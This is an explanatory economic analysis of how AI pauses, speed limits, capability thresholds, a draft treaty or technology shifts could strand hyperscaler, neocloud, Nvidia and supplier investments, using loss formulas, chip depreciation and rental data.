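# Could sudden AI regulation or capability shifts strand data center and chip investments?

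## What is being built, and what it means for it to be stranded

An AI data center is a large building, or a campus of them, filled with specialized chips and the networking, cooling and electrical gear that keep them working. The chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which do the arithmetic of AI models far faster than ordinary processors. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies: Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The first four expect to make $720 billion to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of company reports.

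The buyers hope to earn this money back over many years, but three things could prevent that. Governments could stop the development of more capable models for a time (a pause), slow it (pacing), ban new data centers (a building moratorium) or limit chip sales. The technology could shift so that models need much less computing or run better on different hardware. Or customers could buy less AI than the builders expected. Any of these could leave assets stranded, meaning that they lose value earlier or faster than their owners could reasonably have planned for.

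### From power plants to coal reserves

The idea of a stranded investment comes from the electricity industry. In the 1980s, American demand for power unexpectedly stagnated, and utilities cancelled generating units partway through construction. S&P Global traces the problem to those cancellations, though the name took hold later, in the 1990s. At that time, each utility held a monopoly in its area, and regulators set its prices high enough to repay its investments with a reasonable return. When states moved to let customers choose their supplier, prices looked likely to fall, which would reduce the value of the plants utilities had built under the old system.

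In *Electric Utilities*, a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, Cohen (1998) found that most estimates of the national loss fell between $100 billion and $200 billion, though the full range ran from $10 billion to $500 billion. Power plants accounted for only about a third of the loss. Roughly another third came from long-term contracts to buy power or fuel at prices above those in a competitive market, so a company could have stranded costs from its contracts as well as its physical assets.

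Climate researchers and campaigners later took up the phrase. In *Introduction to Special Issue*, Caldecott traces their argument to a 1989 work by Krause and colleagues, which argued that if the world must limit how much carbon it burns, much of the coal, oil and gas that companies own must stay in the ground, and those companies are worth less than markets assume. The Carbon Tracker Initiative, unaware of the earlier work, reached the same idea in 2011 and called it "unburnable carbon". By then economists, accountants, regulators and investors all had their own definitions of stranded assets. Caldecott and colleagues proposed one to cover them all: assets that have suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion to liabilities". This definition applies whatever the cause, so it includes assets stranded by new technology rather than regulation, such as canals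 after the arrival of railways and sailing ships after the arrival of steamships.

The word "unanticipated" makes that definition hard to apply. According to Cohen, opponents of compensating the utilities argued that restructuring had been in the works for a long time and that managers should have prepared for it. Someone could say much the same to a company that orders chips today. Fitzgerald thinks the four big firms will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". That forecast already allows for the risk, even if nobody knows how to price it.

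### Counting the loss

Suppose something happens on a particular day that changes what an asset is worth. The loss from stranding is

$$L = E - \max(U, A, S)$$

*E* is the value that the owner, at the time of purchase, expected the asset to have on the day in question. It allows for normal aging, so it is usually well below the purchase price. *U* is the value in present use, which is what the asset will earn in its current job over the rest of its life, minus the cost of running it. Later years are discounted because money next year is worth less than money now. *A* is the value in the next-best use, which may be another job or another owner, minus the cost of moving or converting the asset. *S* is scrap value, which is what the parts and materials would sell for, minus the cost of removing them. A sensible owner picks the best of these three options, so only the largest of *U*, *A* and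 *S* counts.

In a hypothetical example, a company buys a chip for $30,000 to develop new models and expects it to be worth $15,000 after three years. At that point a new rule forbids the work, and *U* drops to zero. Another firm would pay $9,000 for the chip to run existing models, and a recycler would pay $500. The loss from stranding is $15,000 minus $9,000, or $6,000. The chip has lost $21,000 in value since purchase, but the owner had planned for $15,000 of that.

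Accountants make a similar comparison. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 36 Impairment of Assets*, an international accounting standard, defines an asset's recoverable amount as the higher of its value in use and its sale value less selling costs. If the asset's book value is higher than that, the company must write it down and record an impairment. The impairment can differ from *L* because book value is based on a depreciation schedule, while *E* is based on what the owner expected. A company that depreciates its chips too slowly will eventually report a large impairment, part of which will be ordinary aging that the accounts had missed.

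*Utility Asset Dispositions in an Era of Climate Change* explains that in normal utility regulation, customers repay the cost of an asset gradually over its life, and the asset becomes stranded when that life is cut short. Ordinary aging is therefore not stranding. Stranding also differs from sunk cost, which is money already spent that the owner cannot recover by selling the asset or using it elsewhere. Much of the price of a custom-built data center is sunk on the day it opens, even if business is excellent.

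A fall in share prices also doesn't show that anything has been stranded. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29, 2026, wiping out $500 billion of market value. Investors were worried about slowing growth in Google's search business. The company's chips were still earning money, and revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out its computing, had more than doubled.

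A cancelled project may strand very little. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that chips are the most expensive part of a data center and usually arrive at the end of construction. A developer who cancels before then loses what they spent on land, design and construction, and perhaps some interest. They also miss out on the profits the finished site might have made, but those profits were never an asset. This could change if buyers commit to fixed chip deliveries years in advance, because the chips may then arrive even if there is no building to put them in.

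A stranded asset can keep operating. Cohen notes that a power plant would probably stay open under competition as long as the market price exceeded its running costs, even if it could never earn back what the utility had spent on it. Likewise, once the owner has paid for a chip, it is worth running whenever it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost, so a wave of stranding might lead to very cheap computing rather than idle data centers.

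### What the money buys

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they draw. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a September conference paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that one gigawatt of AI campus costs about $41 billion. The estimate is based on a representative 200-megawatt campus, which uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes. It holds roughly 84,000 Nvidia chips, in about 1,170 racks of 72. The computing equipment, which ages fastest, costs $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total. The building costs $2.2 billion, and additional power infrastructure, such as substations and the grid connection, costs $0.4 billion.

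Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 gigawatts to come into service in the United States by 2032, and another 118 gigawatts after that. Spending from 2025 to 2032 would total about $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that American railroad investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP between 1865 and 1890. The AI buildout figure in that draft was $8.2 trillion, so the projection grew by a quarter in six months and should be treated with caution. Most of this money is still unspent, and only money that companies have already spent or committed can be stranded.

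The five hyperscalers together made capital investments of about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. For 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh cites a projection of over $800 billion, which would be the first time their capital investments exceeded the cash from their operations. Fitzgerald tallied the latest reports, from the end of October, for all of them except Oracle. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion this year, Alphabet $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. These four companies together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

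These totals are a rough guide to what AI regulation or an AI slump could strand. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that they include spending unrelated to AI, and that the growing use of leased data centers makes them harder to interpret. For example, Amazon's cloud division accounted for only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Commitments to future purchases add to the amount that could be stranded. At the end of September, Alphabet reported $924 billion of these commitments, more than four times its capital budget for the year, plus $152 billion for leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The purchase commitments cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity, and Alphabet can presumably renegotiate some of them.

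### How long the parts last, and what else they can do

In the third quarter, Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went into data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. A chip's economic life, the years in which it earns more than it costs to run, may differ from the six years in the accounts. Chips lose value quickly even when business is good.

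| Asset | Usual life | Next-best use |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | About six years in Alphabet's accounts | Other AI work or another AI customer; some scientific computing |
| Data center building | Seven to 40 years in Alphabet's accounts | Ordinary cloud computing |
| Grid connection and substation | Decades | Any large electricity user on or near the site |
| Power plant | Decades | Selling power to the grid, if it has a connection |
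| Chip factory | Decades for the shell, less for the machines inside | Other advanced chips, such as phone and computer processors |

The building is specialized for AI. A rack of traditional servers often draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well over 100 and increasingly need liquid coolant piped directly to the chips. An owner could fill an AI hall with ordinary servers, but much of the cooling and wiring they paid for would go unused.

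Grid connections keep their value better. They can take years to obtain, and in many places power is the main limit on new data centers, so a site that has one is attractive for that reason alone. Cohen describes a similar case among utilities, in which the buyer of an oil-fired plant in Massachusetts planned to mothball it and build a gas-fired plant on the same site. A power plant can also supply other customers, unless the developer built it to serve one campus directly and never connected it to the grid. Chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars each (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*), but they can make different chips when orders change.

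In all of these cases, the next-best use is worth most when only one owner needs it. If a single company fails, others will be eager to buy its chips and sites. But if a rule or a slump hits everyone at once, the likely buyers will be in trouble too, and the scarcity that made a grid connection valuable may disappear along with the AI demand that caused it.

### Who owns what

The parts of a data center often belong to different companies. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, designs its chips but leaves most of the manufacturing to firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, which own the factories. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, the buyer bears any fall in its value, while Nvidia risks losing future orders.

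Hyperscalers own most of the chips they use and many of the buildings. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that buy chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. They have no other business, such as search or online retail, to fall back on. Developers, property trusts and infrastructure funds put up buildings and lease them to hyperscalers, so a tenant may own the chips but not the building. Meta, for example, has a 20 percent share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029.

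Among the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies with their own data centers. Carpinelli and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic meet their computing needs largely by buying cloud services, so a pause would first affect their business plans and contracts. Utilities own much of the generation and the grid, and if they build for a data center that never uses the power, other customers may have to pay.

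### Training, inference and the price of computing

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training makes a model by running enormous amounts of data through it over weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model for its users. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that training can happen far from any city, wherever power is cheap and plentiful, while inference often needs to be near its users so that answers arrive quickly. Location matters for stranding because inference is the obvious next-best use for a training chip. Distance is probably a modest obstacle for chatbots, whose users already wait seconds for an answer, and a larger one for services that must respond at once.

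Demand for inference depends heavily on its price. Economists measure this sensitivity with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity is above one, a price cut raises total spending because the extra use more than makes up for the lower price, while below one, total spending falls.

The price elasticity of demand also determines how more efficient software affects the need for chips. Meta expects to make its AI product Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Suppose the whole gain comes from needing a tenth as much computing for each answer, and the price also falls tenfold. With an elasticity of one, people would use ten times as much, and Meta would need the same number of chips. At 0.5, use would only about triple, and about two-thirds of the chips would sit idle. At 1.5, use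 would grow about 32-fold, and Meta would need about three times as many chips.

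## How chips lose value in normal times, and what new orders depend on

In the loss formula, *E* is the value an owner expected a chip to have, which depends on how fast chips lose value in normal times. A pause that idles a three-year-old chip causes a large loss if the owner could reasonably expect four more useful years from it, but almost none if the chip would have been nearly worthless by then anyway.

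### What a chip is worth

For a chip, the value in present use, *U*, is a sum over its remaining years:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{r_t - c_t}{(1+d)^t}$$

Here $r_t$ is the rent in year *t*, $c_t$ is the running cost in that year, *d* is the yearly discount rate, and *T* is the last year in which the rent exceeds the running cost. The same formula applies to a company that uses its own chips, because it saves the rent it would otherwise have paid.

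*T* is the chip's economic life, which can end while the chip still works. Newer chips do more computing per unit of electricity, so their owners can charge less for the same work, and the rent on older chips falls. The running cost of an older chip hardly falls, so once the rent drops below that cost, the owner does better to switch the chip off. This can happen sooner where power is scarce, because an old chip takes up electricity and space that a new one could use to earn more.

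The 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes works out to about $67,000 of computing equipment and 2.4 kilowatts of power per chip. Suppose each chip rents for $6.75 an hour, the September 2026 rate for Nvidia's B200 reported in the Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). Suppose also that customers rent it for 7,000 hours a year, about 80 percent of the time. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about 19 cents an hour. Assume that space, repairs and staff bring the total running cost to $1 an hour, whether or not the chip is rented.

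In its first year, the chip earns $47,250 and costs $8,760 to run. It is worth running until the rent falls to about $1.25 an hour. The table uses a discount rate of 10 percent.

| Economic life | Yearly fall in rent | Value when new | Gain or loss on $67,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 43% | $55,000 | −$12,000 |
| Five years | 29% | $75,000 | +$8,000 |
| Seven years | 21% | $94,000 | +$27,000 |

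If the chip lasts five years, the first two years bring in about three-quarters of its value and the last two only about a tenth. An owner who had to stop after three years would still break even. Lower rents from the start would reduce the chip's value much more than stopping early, because the running cost stays the same. If the chip rented for half as much at first and the rent still fell 29 percent a year, it would be worth $23,000 instead of $75,000 and last three years instead of five.

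Chips also break, and in the five-year case, a failure rate of 5 percent a year would reduce the value to about $68,000 and eliminate nearly all the profit. Heatmap's *A Backup Plan for the AI Boom* lists wear from heavy use among the reasons chip values are so uncertain, but gives no figure for it.

By the same calculation, the chip should be worth about $44,000 after one year and $10,600 after three, assuming a five-year life. A rule that made it useless at either point could strand only that remaining value.

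### What chips have rented for

In early September 2026, Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour, according to 정, citing Ornn, a platform for trading AI computing. The newer H200 rented for $4.56 and the B200 for $6.75. The B200 is about two years younger than the H100 and costs about twice as much to rent. If overall rents held steady, that gap would mean a chip's rent falls roughly 30 percent for each year of age, close to the five-year case in the table.

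But rents have been rising. The H100's rent had gone up 22 percent in a month, apparently because companies that couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips rented older ones instead. The neocloud Nebius then raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, Nvidia said on its November earnings call that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Nvidia also said the B300, a newer relative of the B200, rented for over 60 percent more than at its launch. Nvidia has an interest in publicizing such figures, but Ornn's prices also show rents rising.

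Exact rental prices are hard to establish. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of neocloud transactions, while the median advertised rate among 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" hourly rents of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The B200 figure is far above the chip's September rate, but the two may not measure the same thing. Resale prices are much less public. In principle, a used chip should sell for the discounted value of its remaining rent, so resale prices have probably risen too.

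An H100 that rents for $3.28 an hour, 80 percent of the time, brings in about $2.60 an hour on average over the year. That is well above its running cost of $1 an hour, so the H100 is still far from retirement four years after its launch. But part of the rent exists only because new chips are scarce. An owner who bought chips in 2026 expecting the shortage to last has a much higher *E* than one who assumed normal aging. If rents later fall back, the share of the loss that counts as stranding depends on which expectation was reasonable.

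### Models age faster than the chips that run them

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how fast trained models lose their value in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They used 138 weeks of weekly data, up to October 2026, from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between AI models. For each model version, they multiplied the amount of text it processed by its listed price to get its revenue, then calculated its share of the platform's total revenue. They began measuring four weeks after a version first appeared, to give buyers time to adopt it.

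The typical frontier model version, one in the most capable tenth of those available at its release, lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and about 96 percent within a year. Models don't wear out, so all of this decline is obsolescence. Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. In programming, a frontier version's share halved in just nine weeks. There was no decline in translation, perhaps because older models were already good enough.

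These are shares of a market that grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Dollar revenue from the median frontier version still on sale a year later was only about 8 percent lower. OpenRouter's customers can also switch unusually easily, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly.

None of this measures how fast chips age. Zhang and colleagues treat hardware as a separate asset and find no basis for writing off a model over the life of the chips that trained it. Writing off chips over the life of a model would be just as wrong, because a chip that ran last year's best model can usually run this year's. When a new model replaces an old one, the old one's developer loses revenue, but the chip's owner can load the new model. Rapid model obsolescence may even help chip owners, since a frontier lab whose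 models are surpassed within months has to keep renting chips to train new ones.

### The dispute over accounting lives

Companies spread the purchase price of their chips over a fixed number of years, usually in equal amounts, rather than revaluing the chips every month. If a company buys $100 billion of servers, its reported profits fall by $33 billion a year on a three-year schedule, but by only $17 billion a year on a six-year schedule. The company spends the same cash either way, but the longer schedule makes its early profits look better.

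Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against companies, argued in 2025 that the big technology firms were inflating their profits by depreciating AI chips too slowly. Heatmap makes a similar case, noting that Nvidia now releases new high-end chips every year, which reduces the value of the old ones. It claims that all the hyperscalers have changed their accounting in recent years to keep reported depreciation low. It also cites Barclays analysts who cut their earnings estimates for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta by up to 10 percent because they thought other forecasters were underestimating depreciation.

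The industry responds that old chips still earn money. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the company's chips durable, productive assets in high rental demand. A year earlier, in November 2025, Nvidia told investors on a call that customers were fully using its installed chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020, according to VectorShift's summary.

At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened the accounting life of some of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon, citing the pace of AI development, shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five.

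Both sides could be right. The fact that old chips are still busy is good evidence against a three-year economic life, but it doesn't show that value declines in a straight line. In the worked example, a chip that lasts five years is worth $10,600 after three, while a six-year schedule would still value it at $33,500. The difference of about $23,000 comes from ordinary aging. If a pause came at that point, the company might write off the whole $33,500 and blame the regulators, even though the pause had caused less than a third of the loss. If rents stay as high as they were in 2026, though, this $23,000 gap will be much smaller or disappear.

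### Why chipmakers depend on growth

The owner of a chip can do well in a year when the world's stock of chips stays the same size. A chipmaker can't, because it earns its money from new orders. Customers order chips to expand their fleets and to replace the ones they retire:

$$O = (g + \delta)K$$

*O* is the number of chips that owners order in a year, *K* is the size of their fleet at the start of the year, *g* is the fleet's growth rate, and $\delta$ is the share of the fleet that they retire.

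Suppose the owners of a fleet of 100 chips expand it by 60 percent in a year and retire 20 percent of the original chips. They order 80 chips, 60 to expand and 20 as replacements. The next year starts with 160 chips, and the chipmaker plans for the fleet to grow by 60 percent again.

| Fleet growth in the second year | Orders | Compared with plan | Compared with first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 128 | On plan | +60% |
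| 30% | 80 | −38% | No change |
| 0% | 32 | −75% | −60% |

If total computing capacity stops growing, new chip orders are three-quarters below plan, even though every existing chip keeps working until its normal retirement. If growth only slows to 30 percent, orders stay flat.

The assumption that owners retire 20 percent of their chips a year overstates replacement orders. It fits a fleet of steady size whose chips last five years, but a fast-growing fleet consists mostly of young chips. If the fleet has long grown by 60 percent a year and each chip lasts exactly five years, the chips now due for replacement were bought when annual orders were less than a tenth of today's. If owners bought only replacements, orders would fall about 90 percent below plan and recover only as the larger, more recent batches came due. Owners who are short of cash might also delay replacements, while some may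 replace old chips early if new ones save enough electricity.

Short economic lives are bad for chip owners, and Carpinelli and colleagues count short reinvestment cycles among the medium-term risks to the economy. But short lives protect chipmakers, because owners keep ordering replacements even when the fleet stops growing. If owners retire a third of the fleet each year, as they would with a steady fleet and three-year lives, a halt in growth leaves orders 64 percent below plan. With seven-year lives, the shortfall is 81 percent.

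In August 2026, Nvidia forecast that its revenue would rise 70 percent in its next fiscal year, which begins in early 2027. Analysts had expected 44 percent (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). By November, Nvidia had raised its forecast to about 75 percent (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). In the example above, a 75 percent rise would mean orders for 140 chips, so the fleet would have to grow by 68 percent, faster than the year before. The comparison is loose because Nvidia can also increase revenue by charging more for each chip.

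NVIDIA made $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue from data centers in the quarter that ended on October 25, so it has little other revenue to rely on. Orders could also slow even if customers still wanted more chips. In its report for the previous quarter, NVIDIA (2026) warns that buyers may postpone purchases because they lack the capital or a data center ready for the chips.

### Chip factories, memory plants and Nvidia's commitments

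The same arithmetic applies to the factories. If a chip factory can make 128 chips a year and receives orders for 32, it runs at a quarter of capacity, and nobody needs to build another. Factories take years to build and pay off, so their owners want firm commitments from customers before they expand. Nvidia has been making these commitments on a huge scale.

| Date | Nvidia's supply commitments |
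|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion |
| January 2026 | $95 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first two figures come from Fortune (2026), the next two from NVIDIA's July report and the last from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia has also made other commitments, such as renting computing from its own customers. These bring the total to $540 billion, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

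Of the $279 billion in the July report, about $92 billion was due in the rest of the current fiscal year, $87 billion in the next one, $88 billion in the one after that, and $12 billion in later years. Most of it was for memory and manufacturing capacity. Memory accounted for $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay for the change. The most it could lose is therefore less than $279 billion, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

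Nvidia's production costs were about $29 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, $390 billion of supplies would last more than three years. If sales grow as Nvidia forecasts, the supplies would last about two years. If sales fell by 60 percent, as in the example where growth stops, the supplies would last about eight years. Nvidia releases new chips every year, so some of the components would probably be obsolete long before it could use them.

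Nvidia could absorb a large loss. It keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after production costs, so it could halve its prices and still sell each chip for more than it costs to make. Its net income in the October quarter was $65.3 billion. In the first half of the fiscal year, it took a small loss, a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase obligations that it no longer needed after the Chinese government restricted purchases and demand weakened.

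Suppliers are less able to absorb a wrong forecast of demand. Kinsus, a Taiwanese company, makes substrates, the layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of a computer. Under an agreement that Nvidia announced in November 2026, Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the additional capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. If orders collapsed before then, Kinsus could finish the expansion after losing its main reason for building it. Its loss would depend on how much Nvidia had committed to buy and whether other chipmakers wanted the substrates.

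Memory makers have more alternatives, because they can switch some production from AI memory to the ordinary kind used in phones and computers. But if they all switched at once, the price of ordinary memory would fall, and plants that had never made anything for AI would lose revenue too.

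## What a pause or speed limit on AI development would do to existing chips

Chipmakers lose orders as soon as the world's stock of chips stops growing. The effect of a slowdown on companies that already own chips is less obvious. Most proposed rules restrict what a lab may do with its chips but leave the chips free for other work. The owners' loss depends on how well that other work pays once they move many chips to it at the same time.

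### What the rules would stop

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proposals for slowing AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out five principles for a federal law. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the whole industry to go slower. Three of the principles would make companies assess the risks of new models, submit to testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside their labs. These would mostly take up people's time, though the testers could also block a training run, according to a summary by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If they did, the lab would have to find other work for its chips.

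Another principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. After training a significantly more capable model, a lab would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, though Anthropic has started with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). This wait would idle very few chips, because researchers could keep working with the older model and the lab could use the new one for safety work. The main drawback would be slower research. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

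Amodei's last principle could displace many more chips. It would block labs from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposes similar limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what the penalty would be. If the limit were above today's best models, nothing would change at first. Once labs reached it, they could still use their chips to train cheaper models of the same ability,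 but they would have less reason to build bigger training clusters.

In Congress, three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, to be the strongest. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the inputs used to develop frontier models. Computing is the most obvious input, so the center could directly limit how many chips a lab uses for development. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the five-year worked example above, a chip earns about 60 percent of its value in that time, so owners would have a chance to adjust. However, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue an emergency halting order would take effect almost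 immediately, and such an order would give owners no time to adjust.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Labs would then need a permit, and the department could inspect their data centers and adjust its definition of "advanced" (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive humans. Some models already on the market might fit that description, and if the department decided they did, the chips running them would also lose workloads.

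The most detailed plan is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10^23 operations.

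These limits are low for the industry of 2026. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format the treaty uses. Even if the 84,000 chips on Van Nieuwerburgh's representative campus were all H100s running at half that speed, they would finish the largest legal training run in under seven hours.

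The treaty would also ban any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about four years at half speed to reach the training limit. The owner of a single modern rack would therefore have to move it to a monitored facility or accept inspectors, who would at first need physical access to the chips. Owners in treaty countries could keep running existing models, but owners elsewhere could lose the use of their chips entirely.

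| Rule | What it would stop | What the chips could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period (Amodei) | Using a new model for capability research for 60 to 90 days | Almost everything, including the same research with an older model |
| Capability thresholds (Amodei; Altman and Brockman) | Training or deploying more capable models without enough safeguards | Running permitted models and training cheaper ones |
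| Bounds on inputs (SAFE AI Act) | Development that uses more than a set amount of computing | Inference and work for other customers |
| Pause and permits (Ban Superintelligence Act) | Developing advanced AI, and perhaps running some existing models | Running the models that remain legal |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Running existing models at monitored sites |

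### What happens when training chips move to inference

Suppose a rule forbids the work that a share *s* of the world's AI chips now do, and that all the other chips do inference. The owners of the displaced chips offer them for inference too. If *s* is 40 percent, there are now 100 chips for every 60 that did this work before. Rents have to fall until customers want all of them. If the price elasticity of demand for computing is a constant *e*, the new rent $r_1$ compared with the old rent $r_0$ is

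$$\frac{r_1}{r_0} = (1-s)^{1/e}$$

| Share of chips displaced | Fall in rent at *e* = 0.8 | Fall in rent at *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 14% |
| 40% | 47% | 29% |
| 60% | 68% | 46% |

The fall in rents would affect every chip, because customers won't pay more for a chip that has always done inference than for an equally good one that has just switched from training. Rents would fall as much for a neocloud that has never rented a chip to a frontier lab as for a company whose training cluster had just shut down. Customers would gain from cheaper AI.

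How far rents fall depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is probably lower than that for AI services. If chips account for half the price of a service, a 10 percent fall in rent makes the service only 5 percent cheaper. Customers also need time to find uses for extra computing, so rents could fall further in the first few months than they would over a few years. But a shortage like that of 2026 would soften the fall, because some customers still waiting for chips would take the displaced ones at close to the old rent.

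Long contracts would delay the fall for some owners, because a lab that has agreed to rent chips at a fixed price still owes that price if it can no longer train on them. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) indicates how much one lab could owe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

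As before, a chip's value falls by a larger percentage than its rent. In the five-year example, the $67,000 chip was worth $44,000 after one year. The next table shows what it would be worth if a rule displaced 40 percent of the world's chips at that point.

| What happens to rents afterward | *e* = 1.5 (rent falls 29%) | *e* = 0.8 (rent falls 47%) |
|---|---|---|
| They return to their old path after two years | $30,000 | $20,000 |
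| They stay low and keep falling 29% a year as chips age | $23,000 | $12,000 |
| They stay low but fall only 15% a year as chips age | $38,000 | $18,000 |

In the middle row, a 29 percent fall in rent removes almost half the chip's value. The bottom row is more favorable because it assumes that owners buy fewer new chips. A collapse in orders badly hurts Nvidia but extends the economic life of the chips it has already sold.

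Growing demand could also use up the surplus. Displacing 40 percent of chips increases the supply for inference by two-thirds. If no new chips arrived and demand at any given price grew 60 percent a year, rents would return to their old level in about 13 months. At 30 percent growth, it would take about two years.

It is harder to predict whether demand would keep growing without better models. Companies have barely begun to use AI in many jobs, and a fixed set of models would give them time to build products that don't go out of date within months. But some customers are waiting for models that can do things today's can't, and they would have no reason to buy more. Zhang and colleagues found rapid turnover among model versions, but it came mostly from newer rivals. A pause would mean fewer of those, so the finding doesn't show whether demand would keep growing.

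### How many chips a rule would displace

Little public information exists on how the world's AI computing is divided between training, research and inference. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $2 billion on inference. Most of the remaining $5 billion went to experiments and other research, and a smaller part went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. OpenAI has many more users now than in 2024, so the inference share could be quite different.

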